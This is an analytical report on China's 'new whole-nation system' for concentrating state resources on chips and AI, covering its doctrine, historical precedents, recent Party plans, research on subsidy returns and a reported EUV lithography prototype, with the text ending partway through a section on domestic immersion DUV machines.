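# China's "new whole-nation system" for AI and chips

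## What the new whole-nation system is and where it came from

The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is a doctrine of the Chinese Communist Party under which the state concentrates the country's public and private resources on technologies it considers essential. The Party has promoted it since 2019 under its general secretary, Xi Jinping, who applied it to artificial intelligence in April 2025. The word "new" distinguishes it from the older whole-nation system (举国体制), the practice of directing people, money and institutions toward a single state goal, such as the atomic bomb or Olympic medals. The new version combines state direction with markets and private firms, at least in official descriptions.

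The six-character Chinese name for the system has no settled English translation. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) uses "new-style whole-of-nation system". The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* uses "New National System" in its title and also records "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". The official English is "a new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide", which appears in *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十七次会议强调* (2022), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on a meeting Xi chaired.

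Much of the doctrine's urgency comes from chips. AI developers need advanced chips for compute, the processing power to train and run their models. Making those chips requires lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light or, for the finest circuits, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength. Export controls, mainly American and Dutch, restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Party uses the term "chokepoint technology" (卡脖子技术, literally "neck-gripping technology") for technology that China must import and foreign governments can cut off.

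### The definition

The phrase "new whole-nation system" is older than the campaign. Naughton and colleagues found it in use in 2011, when the Ministry of Science and Technology held a seminar in Shanghai on running large state projects in a market economy. Xi used it in October 2015 when he explained the coming Five-Year Plan. Li and Yu (2023), two scholars at Fudan University, quote successive Party texts that describe the system differently. In 2015 the leadership wanted to "bring into play" the system's advantages, which suggested that China already had one. In October 2019 the Fourth Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called on the country to "build" a new whole-nation system for tackling key core technologies "under the conditions of a socialist market economy". This wording gave the system a specific purpose and suggested that it still had to be built.

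A fuller definition came in September 2022, from a Party commission on reform that Xi chairs. The United States had just put new controls on the sale of AI chips to Chinese customers, and a Bloomberg report carried by TIME described senior officials as angry that tens of billions of dollars for the chip industry had not produced breakthroughs. The Party released only excerpts of the document. Cheung (2025) translates the definition in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*. It is one very long sentence that describes "an organizational model and operating mechanism".

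The system serves "the major needs of the country", so the state, rather than companies looking for a profitable product, chooses the problems. Chinese scholars define its scope fairly narrowly. Naughton and colleagues cite Li Zhe, a researcher at a science-policy academy, who thinks the system is generally unsuitable for innovation aimed at market competition and for open-ended basic research.

The system targets "key core technologies" and chokepoints, but the government has never published an authoritative list of these. The closest thing to one is a set of 35 chokepoint technologies, including semiconductors and lithography machines, described in 2018 by Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper close to the science ministry. According to Cheung, Chinese media counted 14 of them as still unsolved in 2023. Xinhua reported that the commission also asked for work on technologies where China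 could have a first-mover advantage. The doctrine therefore covers two different tasks, replacing existing imports and reaching new technologies first. Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, a policy brief for IGCC and MERICS, two research institutes in California and Berlin, argues that there are too many priorities. Outside researchers have counted around fifty candidate technologies, and he doubts that anyone can concentrate resources on that many.

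The next clause, which looks the most surprising in a doctrine of state mobilization, gives the market the "decisive role" in allocating resources, while the state makes better use of its own. This probably means that the Party picks the targets and the market helps to settle who does the work, at what cost and partly with whose money. A literal reading would let prices and competition decide where the money goes, but the phrase is a stock one. Xi used it in a 2014 speech to China's top scientists, in which he also praised socialism's ability to concentrate effort on major undertakings. The 2022 meeting also called for an authoritative command system under the Party's central leadership.

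Another clause calls for clearer responsibility. Beijing treats most details as secret, but Naughton and colleagues pieced together the usual arrangement from scattered Chinese descriptions. The government sets a target, often a finished product, and appoints a lead organization, typically a state-owned enterprise or research institute, to be responsible for reaching it.

The definition also counts China's "vast domestic market demand" as a resource. A new domestic chip or machine tool tends to be worse than the import it replaces, and its maker improves it by selling it and fixing what customers complain about. A large home market can supply those first customers, particularly if the state presses them to buy Chinese. Party writers emphasize this advantage. Qiushi's *充分发挥新型举国体制优势* (2025), a commentary from the Party's main theoretical journal, places the size of the market alongside the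 political system in its account of what is new.

Last, the system combines "national strategic" scientific forces with "social resources". According to the Jamestown Foundation, the first group includes national laboratories, elite universities and state firms, along with technology champions such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The second includes anyone else who can contribute, such as private firms, local governments and venture capital funds.

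### Two Bombs, One Satellite

Party writers argue for the doctrine mostly from history, and they rely most on the precedent of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them and a satellite. Crash work began in the mid-1950s. After the final break with the Soviet Union, the Party created a Central Special Commission in 1962 under Premier Zhou Enlai, who reported directly to Mao Zedong and the Party's top leadership. The commission coordinated 26 ministries and about 900 organizations.

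China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and put its first satellite into orbit in April 1970. Some accounts misdate the effort, including Groenewegen-Lau, who places it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The dates matter because the first bomb came only two years after the commission was formed and many years after the work started. That makes it harder to credit the commission with the whole programme, though it deserves credit for finishing it.

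China was poor when the programme ran, so the leadership funded only a handful of projects that it considered vital to national security. The state picked a scientific leader first, then built a team and a supply of materials around that person. Jia, Ying and Liu (2022), in *"点将配兵"与重大突破*, call this "naming the general, then assigning the troops".

It is less clear how much the scientists did without foreign help. Cheung argues that most Chinese research under Mao copied foreign designs, while the strategic weapons sector had to innovate because nobody would sell to it. Naughton and colleagues, including Cheung, had earlier written that the old whole-nation projects relied heavily on absorbing and reverse-engineering foreign technology. The two descriptions overlap only in part, since the earlier one covers everything from the 1950s onwards. Even without foreign help, though, Chinese physicists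 knew that a bomb was possible, which removed much of the uncertainty from a poor country's decision to fund one.

In a 2021 article in the Chinese journal *Management World*, Lu Feng and He Pengyu attributed the completion of major national tasks to special institutions with authority from the very top. Such institutions are useful because each ministry commands its own staff, budget and factories, and none can give orders to another, yet building a bomb requires metallurgy, chemistry, electronics, railways and the army. A commission above the ministries can settle their disputes and move people between them. Zhou was unusually well placed to do this because he ran both the commission, which was a Party body, and the government.

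Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Naughton and colleagues quote, makes much the same argument about the present. He argues that whoever organizes work on core technologies needs enough political authority to mobilize very different organizations, and that only the government has it. The Party acted on this reasoning when it created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023.

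The argument explains well how a top priority can override the ordinary bureaucracy, but it works less well as the number of priorities grows. If a commission tells every ministry to put fifty projects first, the ministries have little guidance about which ones to favor.

### The other precedents, and the case of chips

The leadership set up another top-level commission after the Western sanctions of 1989, and one more after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The later commission still oversees a weapons drive that, by Cheung's account, started work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons and stealth fighters. These, too, are military projects with the state as the only buyer.

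Chinese people also commonly hear the term in sport. The Olympic programme selects athletes through local competitions and several further tiers, then trains the best for a national team. Groenewegen-Lau thinks this is a better guide to today's technology policy than the bomb programme. The state leaves daily management to trusted partners and looks for an outside measure of success. In sport it uses medals, and in industry it often uses exports, because Beijing does not fully trust what local officials report about their own companies. The comparison is helpful but limited, since the rules of an Olympic event don't change while athletes train for it.

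Some programmes had high-level backing but lacked the resources to match. Deng Xiaoping put economic growth first, and under him the state cut strategic research sharply. The 863 Program, a high-technology research plan from 1986, ran on what Cheung calls "shoestring budgets".

Money returned with the 16 megaprojects in the science plan for 2006–2020. Officials first used the phrase "new whole-nation system" to describe these projects. Groenewegen-Lau credits the megaprojects with the Beidou navigation satellites, the C919 airliner and Huawei's 5G equipment. Huawei is notable on that list because it is a private company whose customers can buy elsewhere.

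State planning has a much worse record in chips than in nuclear weapons. Chips entered China's state plans in 1956, about when the weapons programme began, according to Tiffert's chapter *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, from Stanford's Hoover Institution. China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after the United States and a year after its own first nuclear bomb. By the 1970s it was far behind some of its neighbours in chips.

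From 1990 to 2014 the government tried a series of state-led projects. It imported machinery, formed joint ventures, sent students abroad, hired expatriates and obtained foreign designs both legally and illegally. These projects fell far short of their goals, although they left behind firms such as SMIC that matter today. Chinese companies improved quickly, but their foreign competitors improved faster, and the market for each new generation of chips was harder to enter than the last. In 2014 the government responded with a larger effort, including the Big Fund, a state vehicle for investing in chip companies.

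A supporter of the whole-nation system can fairly reply that chips never really had it, though this is only a partial answer. None of the earlier top-level commissions that Naughton and colleagues describe took chips as its main task, so the industry may have had plans and subsidies without the authority that Lu and He consider essential. But chips were among the 16 megaprojects, as Tiffert notes, and the same form of organization that produced a satellite network did not close the gap in chips.

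*充分发挥新型举国体制优势* (2024), a commentary in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes chokepoints to a general weakness in China's capacity to innovate as a system, which no single successful project would fix.

### What is supposed to be new

Chinese analysts usually mention two changes from the Mao-era model. Cheung summarizes them from an article in a state magazine. First, planners used to give a project to a single research organization within one industry, and now they choose teams competitively from many. Second, the state wants markets to bear more of the cost. The first contrast is overstated, because Zhou's commission already had to coordinate 900 organizations, but choosing teams competitively does seem to be a real change.

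The standard example is Chang'e 4, which in January 2019 made the first soft landing on the far side of the Moon. Its managers accepted research bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry, including ones with a record of cutting engineering costs. Xi has credited the new whole-nation system with the mission. According to Qiushi, the wider lunar programme involved 3,000 organizations and nearly 100,000 people. Chang'e 4 illustrates one half of the new doctrine, competition for state contracts, but has little to do with the other half, market money and consumer demand, because the state was the only buyer for a lunar lander.

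A case from the chip industry suggests that older practices persist. Naughton and colleagues examined an innovation consortium working on gallium nitride devices for high-frequency electronics. Such consortia bring together firms, universities and institutes to solve a specified technical problem. A state-owned electronics group leads this one, and only two of the 11 enterprises among its 21 participants are private. Other consortia may differ, but the researchers chose this one because they considered its features representative.

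The historical record has a more basic weakness as evidence because the Party's accounts favor its successes. Qiushi's list of achievements includes the bombs, crewed spaceflight and high-speed rail but omits the chip projects of 1990 to 2014. Working out how often concentrated effort succeeds would require a list of everything the state concentrated on, including the projects it quietly dropped, and no such list is public.

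The successes also share features that chip development lacks. Li and Yu group Two Bombs, One Satellite with the American Manhattan and Apollo projects. All had a single clear goal, a person or organization plainly responsible for it, and managers who did not have to worry about cost. Li and Yu therefore find few useful past models for a system that must operate in a market.

Groenewegen-Lau is somewhat more hopeful about part of the agenda. He expects the system to do best where China can emulate an established technology, and thinks lithography equipment may be one such case. He puts AI among the fields that depend on companies' own initiative.

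Even if he is right about lithography, a working machine is only the first step. A country needs only a few bombs, can spend almost anything on each, and has an army that doesn't compare suppliers. Cheung notes that the original work in Mao's weapons programme seems to have been confined to research and development, and that production remained low. A chip factory has to make very large numbers of nearly identical parts at a price customers will accept, and Chinese customers have often preferred foreign products. According to Tiffert, even provincial and local governments looking for safer investments commonly passed over Chinese chip firms for foreign ones with better technology.

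## What official documents ask for in AI and chips

Official documents apply the new whole-nation system most clearly to chips. They give AI more attention than before, but mostly through policies to spread its use. The two main texts are Xinhua's summary of an April 2025 Politburo meeting and the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030.

### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body, holds a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, the members discuss the subject and Xi gives a speech. The public sees only a carefully worded summary, which also shows lower officials and companies what the leadership wants.

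The Politburo's collective study session on 25 April 2025 was about AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the summary in full as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The new whole-nation system appears once, in the opening paragraph, where Xi calls on the country to "give full play" to the system's advantages. The summary doesn't explain which parts of AI the system should cover.

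In a later, more specific passage, Xi wanted China to "concentrate our efforts" on core technologies, and he named advanced chips and foundational software (operating systems, compilers and other programs that applications depend on) as examples. The Chinese for "concentrate our efforts" (集中力量) also opens the Party's old slogan about concentrating power to do great things. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, prints the Chinese text, where the phrase occurs only in this passage. The CSIS version also includes a sentence, missing from the Georgetown translation, in which Xi admits to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and key core technologies.

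Elsewhere Xi called for an innovation system "led by enterprises", working with universities, research institutes and users. The policy tools he listed were intellectual property, taxes and public spending, government procurement, access to facilities, and finance for technology firms. Many governments use all of these, and none of them requires a Party commission with power over the ministries.

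Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues that Xi paired strong state support with an acceptance that the market delivers the breakthroughs. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of specialist responses to the session. She adds that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models had drawn worldwide attention that winter, had not changed the strategy. The passage on enterprises supports her, but part of her reading comes from the doctrine's earlier definitions. The summary mentions the market only as a place with plenty of room for growth, and "enterprises" can include state-owned ones.

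Helen Toner of CSET was struck that the summary of Xi's remarks does not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, older branches of the field. Toner warns against reading too much into one summary, since Chinese agencies were already regulating generative AI. The omission is better evidence of what the leadership chose to stress in public than of what it knew.

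The only earlier Politburo study session on AI took place on 31 October 2018. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the session's summary doesn't contain the term "whole-nation system", with or without "new". That proves little by itself, because the Party's campaign for it began only a year later. Xi did want core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", but along a path "guided by demand and driven by the market". The 2018 summary also doesn't mention chips, which is a more telling difference. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China between the two sessions.

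Xi also said more about risk in 2025 than in 2018. In 2018 he asked for AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable" in a sentence about preventing possible harms. In 2025 he repeated the phrase in a full paragraph on "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for faster lawmaking and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing for DigiChina, took this as a sign that regulation was imminent. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, were more cautious. They agreed that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", but noted that Xi named no particular danger and that standards agencies already had detailed work plans. Their caution seems right, given how general the paragraph is.

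### Chips and AI in the Five-Year Plan

The Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the new plan on 23 October 2025, and the government issued the full plan in March 2026. The key passage is in paragraph 11 of the proposals. In Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, an unofficial translation, the Party resolves to improve the new whole-nation system, "adopt extraordinary measures" and achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in areas such as these:

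- integrated circuits, meaning chips
- industrial machine tools
- high-end instruments
- basic software
- advanced materials
- biomanufacturing

The Party wants breakthroughs across "the full chain", which for chips includes materials and manufacturing equipment as well as the finished product. The plan repeats the list in its eighth chapter. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, translates the same phrase as "unconventional measures".

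AI is not on the list. The proposals cover it three paragraphs later, under digital development. The plan puts it in a separate section on "strategic frontiers", alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, and then gives it most of three chapters on compute, data, adoption and regulation.

I think it would go too far, though, to read the drafting as placing AI entirely outside the new whole-nation system. The call to improve that system comes at the start of the eighth chapter, so it also covers the frontier section. The first items under AI in that section are AI chips and their basic software, which belong to two of the six priority sectors.

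The planners probably reserve emergency measures for things China struggles to make, and rely on companies and wider adoption for AI models, where the government already considers Chinese firms leaders in open-source work.

AI is still a high priority. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a second set of comments, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Much of the attention is on "AI+", an initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan covers general-purpose AI in a short phrase about exploring possible paths towards it.

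The planners want companies to build and run data centers on market terms, while the state monitors and schedules computing power nationally. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks export controls explain the planners' interest in efficient use of computing power. She argues that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up, but that it can get more out of the chips China already has. If she is right, "extraordinary measures" may do less for chipmaking than the phrase implies.

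The state can also steer companies without giving them orders. Charles Sun of Yale notes that the plan calls for the government to buy computing services and domestic technology. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, so a Chinese product could win even if it cost somewhat more. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. By Sun's account, the state doesn't tell firms which models to build or which chips to adopt, but it makes the domestic choice the cheapest. He leaves open whether the technical bets behind those subsidies are sound.

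The plan's entry on chips covers older and advanced manufacturing processes, equipment, materials, processors and memory. It sets no numerical target and does not mention lithography by name. A more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing followed in September 2026. That plan makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority for strengthening the industry's foundations, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

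Nobody outside the leadership knows exactly what the "extraordinary measures" are. Goodrich (2025), in *Beijing Calls for "Extraordinary Measures" to Boost Tech Self-Sufficiency*, makes an informed guess that they will mean more money, more political pressure and harder targets. His closest precedent is Xi's campaign against poverty, which also promised extraordinary effort. He suggests that Beijing could again send teams of Party officials to supervise the work, and have executives and researchers sign pledges that tie their careers to results. The methods the plan lists after the phrase, such as competitive bidding and special arrangements for assigning talent, mostly refine existing practice.

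### From the Commission to the laboratory

The Central Science and Technology Commission heads the system. The Party created it in March 2023 to replace four leading groups, which were committees of senior officials. Naughton and colleagues explain that such groups mainly coordinate, while the Commission can make policy and issue authoritative documents in its own name. Its formal tasks include reviewing national strategy, choosing major research projects and coordinating the national laboratories. Cheung thinks choosing the projects probably matters most.

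In June 2024 it emerged that the Commission's director was Ding Xuexiang, a former materials researcher who had spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. Naughton and colleagues had expected Xi to chair it himself. Ding is executive vice-premier, one step below the post Zhou Enlai held when he ran the bomb commission, so his authority over the ministries probably depends more on the leader's backing than Zhou's did. Xi keeps the final say. The Party has not published the names of the other members.

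The science ministry acts as the Commission's secretariat. Its staff draft the detailed plans, supervise major projects and manage the new whole-nation system from day to day. Before the reorganization the ministry had only 364 authorized posts, or more than 1,000 people including its affiliated bodies. It gained influence from the reorganization but lost control of the high-technology industrial zones to the industry ministry. Cheung also reports considerable resentment among scientists that officials with limited expertise control research money.

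Much of the organized research then goes to innovation consortia. About two dozen operate under the agency that supervises the central government's state-owned enterprises. State agencies decide to create most of these and assign a state-owned enterprise to lead each one. Their fields include industrial software, machine tools, advanced materials and networks for sharing compute. The provinces have thousands of looser consortia, which local organizations usually form for commercial reasons.

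This arrangement leaves some of the old fragmentation in place. The Commission's secretariat is in one ministry, a different agency supervises the central consortia, and the industry ministry oversees the high-technology economy. The Commission has the rank to settle disputes among them, but someone must first bring each dispute to it.

Another route is open bidding, or "unveiling the list" (揭榜挂帅). The Chinese name roughly means taking down a posted notice and assuming command. As Groenewegen-Lau describes it, the state and industry together define a problem, publish it with funding attached, and invite research organizations to solve it. The new plan calls for refining this method and "race-track" selection, which presumably sets several teams to work on the same problem. It also proposes prizes and subsidies that the state pays only after the work is done.

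Open bidding makes most sense when officials can describe a solution in advance and test it, such as a component that has to meet a given specification. It could also let in a capable team that the ministry didn't know about. In the central consortia, by contrast, the state picks the leader before the research starts. Public documents don't show how much chip work goes through each route.

The planners seem to want companies to have more control. Leading firms on state projects are to get more freedom to choose the technical approach, pick their partners and divide the money. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at CSET, notes in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the previous plan had a single call to strengthen companies' role in innovation, while the new one gives the subject a chapter. He takes this as a tacit admission that discoveries in state laboratories still fail to reach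 industry. State-owned companies lead the central consortia, however, which is hard to square with the aim of giving companies more control.

### Is there a shortlist?

The system can concentrate resources only if someone has set priorities. Groenewegen-Lau doubted that anyone can concentrate on some 50 technologies. In 2024 he found no public evidence of a shortlist of top priorities and no list of the organizations responsible for each technology. Research funding, investment, publications and patents showed no clear ranking either.

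The six sectors in the new plan weaken his finding a little, because the list is public, comes from the top of the Party and starts with chips. But each sector is a whole industry. "Advanced materials" alone could cover specialty steels, ceramics, high-purity quartz and superconductors, and the words "such as" leave room for more sectors. The plan also has separate, often overlapping boxes for six industrial foundations, ten new industries and eight frontier fields, so an official could cite it to justify almost any advanced technology.

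The planners also intend to draw up a "national list of critical and emerging technologies". This might eventually serve as the missing shortlist, but it appears in the plan's section on frontier research, and the plan doesn't commit the government to publishing it.

Defenders of the system can argue that its real priorities are secret, and there is decent evidence for this. The government never released its long-term science plan for 2021–2035. The science minister, Yin Hejun, said in 2024 that the Commission had approved several major national projects, but Cheung found only one that officials had announced, on deep-earth exploration and minerals. The Commission also has special working groups on undisclosed subjects. A secret project on EUV lithography is also consistent with this.

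It is easier to keep a few projects secret than to make a whole economy follow secret priorities. Thousands of companies, local governments and investors decide where to put their own money, and they can't follow a ranking they have never seen. A large enough shift of resources should also leave some trace in the funding and patent data, though classified work might not. So Groenewegen-Lau's doubt still looks reasonable for the system as a whole, even if a few projects, probably including some in chips, get the concentrated support the doctrine describes.

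### Intentions, money and results

Official texts are fairly good evidence of intent, because officials' careers depend on following them. When chips head the list in the Party's proposals, the national plan and then the plan for the electronics industry, officials at every level know they should favor chips. The texts are much less useful for tracing money. The passage on "extraordinary measures" has no budget attached, and none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures chips or AI specifically. The target for total research spending, growth of more than 7% a year, covers every field and is "anticipatory" rather than binding.

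Official claims about results need even more care. On 29 September 2026 state television reported Yin's announcement that China had made new breakthroughs in chips and led the world in open-source AI models. The report gave the country's total research spending for 2025, over 3.92 trillion yuan, but no chip, machine or production figure to support the claim. Goodrich points out that the anti-poverty campaign brought allegations of doctored statistics, since officials under extreme pressure had reason to report success. He expects Beijing to declare victory on self-sufficiency by 2030 whatever happens, though he also expects some of the progress to be real.

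## Evidence from the chip industry: spending, productivity and lithography

The chip industry is a good test of Groenewegen-Lau's prediction that the new whole-nation system will do best at emulating established technologies, perhaps including lithography. His other examples are atomic bombs, navigation satellites, space stations and high-speed rail. He also observes that China does well at early research and mass production, but badly at the slow work in between, turning an invention into a reliable product. Copying should make that work easier, because engineers know that a solution exists and roughly what it looks like.

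Economists have mostly found that Chinese subsidies bring poor returns. Lithography has gone better for the government. China has a prototype EUV machine that has not yet made a working chip, and it has started building DUV machines in very small numbers.

### Money and productivity

The Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies, raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly 687 billion yuan (about $95 billion) in total. In 2026 China pledged up to a trillion yuan for chips, satellites and computing combined.

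Even the Big Fund is small next to Chinese industrial policy as a whole. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favored industries cost about 4% of GDP a year. At the economy's present size, that is around 5.5 trillion yuan a year, or eight times what the Big Fund has raised in total. The comparison is rough, since the fund can recover some of its money by selling its shares.

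The three economists used the accounts of listed companies, the land registry and a model of the economy to estimate how far industrial policy pushes workers and capital into the wrong firms. Subsidies tend to make firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers hold production down. Overall, they estimate that industrial policy lowers China's total factor productivity (the output it gets from a given amount of labor and capital) by about 1.2%. With the same labor and capital, that means about 1.2% less output, or some 1.7 trillion yuan a year. The estimate covers all favored industries, and the effect of chip policy can't be separated out.

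*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) compares the direct government subsidies paid to listed Chinese firms with each firm's productivity before and after. China has required these firms to disclose and briefly describe each subsidy since 2007, and the total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The researchers used a language model and manual checks to sort the payments into seven types. Less productive firms tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies for research or new equipment did not raise productivity growth either, although employment did go up.

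The employment result suggests that some of the money was meant to support jobs. The disclosures include payments for keeping jobs stable, hiring disabled people and promoting "national unity", and there is no reason to expect these to make a firm more productive. They can't explain why the research subsidies did poorly, but one reason may be that a firm that receives a research grant can cut its own research budget by the same amount.

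Branstetter and colleagues describe their analysis as largely descriptive. Officials may favor firms already in trouble, whose productivity might have fallen anyway. The data also leave out indirect support, such as cheap loans, and all unlisted companies, including Huawei, which is a serious gap for chips.

*Does Made in China 2025 Work for China?*, by Branstetter and Li, comes closer to a causal test. It compares listed firms targeted by Made in China 2025, a government plan for advanced manufacturing that includes chips, with other listed firms before and after the plan's launch. The targeted firms seem to have received more innovation subsidies, but Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that these firms spent more on research, filed more patents, or became more productive or profitable.

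Some studies are more positive, but their results seem to depend on the method. Branstetter and colleagues describe two conflicting results on Innofund, a state fund for small technology firms. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched recipients with similar firms and found that the grants increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant, and found no effect on patents, survival or venture funding. The comparison at the cutoff is more convincing, because firms that win grants may differ from other firms in ways that matching doesn't account for.

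### Why low returns don't settle the matter

These studies are a strong argument against subsidies as a way to make China richer, but weaker evidence about a security programme. The government wants chips that no foreign country can cut off, and it may accept domestic equipment that costs more and works less well than imports as a form of insurance. A company making such equipment would look unproductive in the data until imports stopped. A government might also accept many failures to get one working lithography machine, and an average return would hardly reflect that machine's value.

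Howell (2017), in *Picking winners in China*, considered a version of this defense, that a few big successes might repay the cost of many weak results, but the evidence didn't support it. Subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries, but the subsidized firms performed worse economically, and it was doubtful that the benefits to society justified the cost. But Howell was writing before the main export controls, when a domestic substitute was less valuable as insurance.

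People can use the insurance argument to justify almost any amount of waste unless somebody checks whether the missing technology arrives. China has at least two measures of this. The better known is the Chinese media's tally of chokepoints, which fell from 35 in 2018 to 14 in 2023. That drop is impressive if the count is right, but the tally gives every item the same weight, so a type of stainless steel counts as much as a lithography machine. It also doesn't specify whether "solved" means a laboratory sample or a product that factories buy.

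The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state advisory body, was less cheerful. In a 2019 study that Cheung summarizes, it found China behind the world's leaders in 15 of 26 industries and put chips among the five with the widest gaps. The others were:

- operating systems and industrial software
- core information equipment for smart manufacturing
- aircraft engines
- agricultural equipment

In an update that Cheung dates to 2023, the academy expected that by 2030 China's civil aircraft, robots and high-end machine tools would reach the world's advanced ranks, but that all five industries with the widest gaps would still be behind. The academy's forecast deserves more weight than the media tally because a state body gains little politically by predicting failure, though it might gain research money.

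Progress within chipmaking is also uneven. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add thin layers of material. This comparison overstates their progress because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment. China has had no comparable success in lithography.

### Waste and corruption

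The best-known failure is Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), founded in Wuhan in 2017 to build an advanced chip factory for about 128 billion yuan. Its founders had no real experience in the industry, but they recruited a famous former executive of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. HSMC ran out of money in 2020, and the local government took it over. It closed in 2021 without having made a commercial chip.

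Local ambition was a large part of the problem, and a common one. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary by Stanford's SCCEI of research by Fang, Li and Lu, reports that cities often imitate each other's industrial policies, and that firms in the imitating cities had lower revenue, profits and productivity. A defender of the new whole-nation system could say that this is why Beijing wants more central control.

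Central funding had problems too. In 2022 Party investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several executives at the company that managed its investments. The cases don't show how much the fund lost to corruption. The government still launched the larger third phase less than two years later.

### The EUV prototype

EUV lithography is the hardest test of the copying prediction, because only one company, the Dutch manufacturer ASML, has mastered it. ASML sells EUV machines for around $250 million each and has never sold one to a customer in China. Lasers in the machine hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light.

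According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. It nearly fills a factory floor, while ASML's is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match ASML's dimensions, the engineers built a much larger machine to get more power. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

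The government runs the project as part of a chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders. State-owned enterprises usually lead innovation consortia, whereas Huawei is a private company. It also designs chips and sells the phones they go into, so it needs the machine to work.

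The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, and Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognized former colleagues on the project who were also using aliases. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan.

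Some of the parts are also foreign. The project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together, and earn a bonus when they succeed. A camera films each desk.

The optics are the prototype's main weakness. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain similar ones. A state optics institute in Changchun found a way to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Copying may have gone more slowly here because disassembling a mirror reveals its shape and materials but not how Zeiss polishes it.

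The government's target is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028. People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

Most of this account comes from two anonymous people, with further sources for some details. Public records support parts of it. The Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and a team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography.

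The project almost certainly exists. How well the machine works is much less certain, because nobody independent has published measurements of it. Huawei also keeps its teams apart, and few employees know the full scope of the work, so even an honest insider could be wrong about how the whole project is going.

### The first domestic immersion machines

China has made more progress with immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to print finer patterns. These are the most advanced lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers can use. A factory can print still finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but more of the chips turn out defective. SMIC makes its most advanced chips this way.

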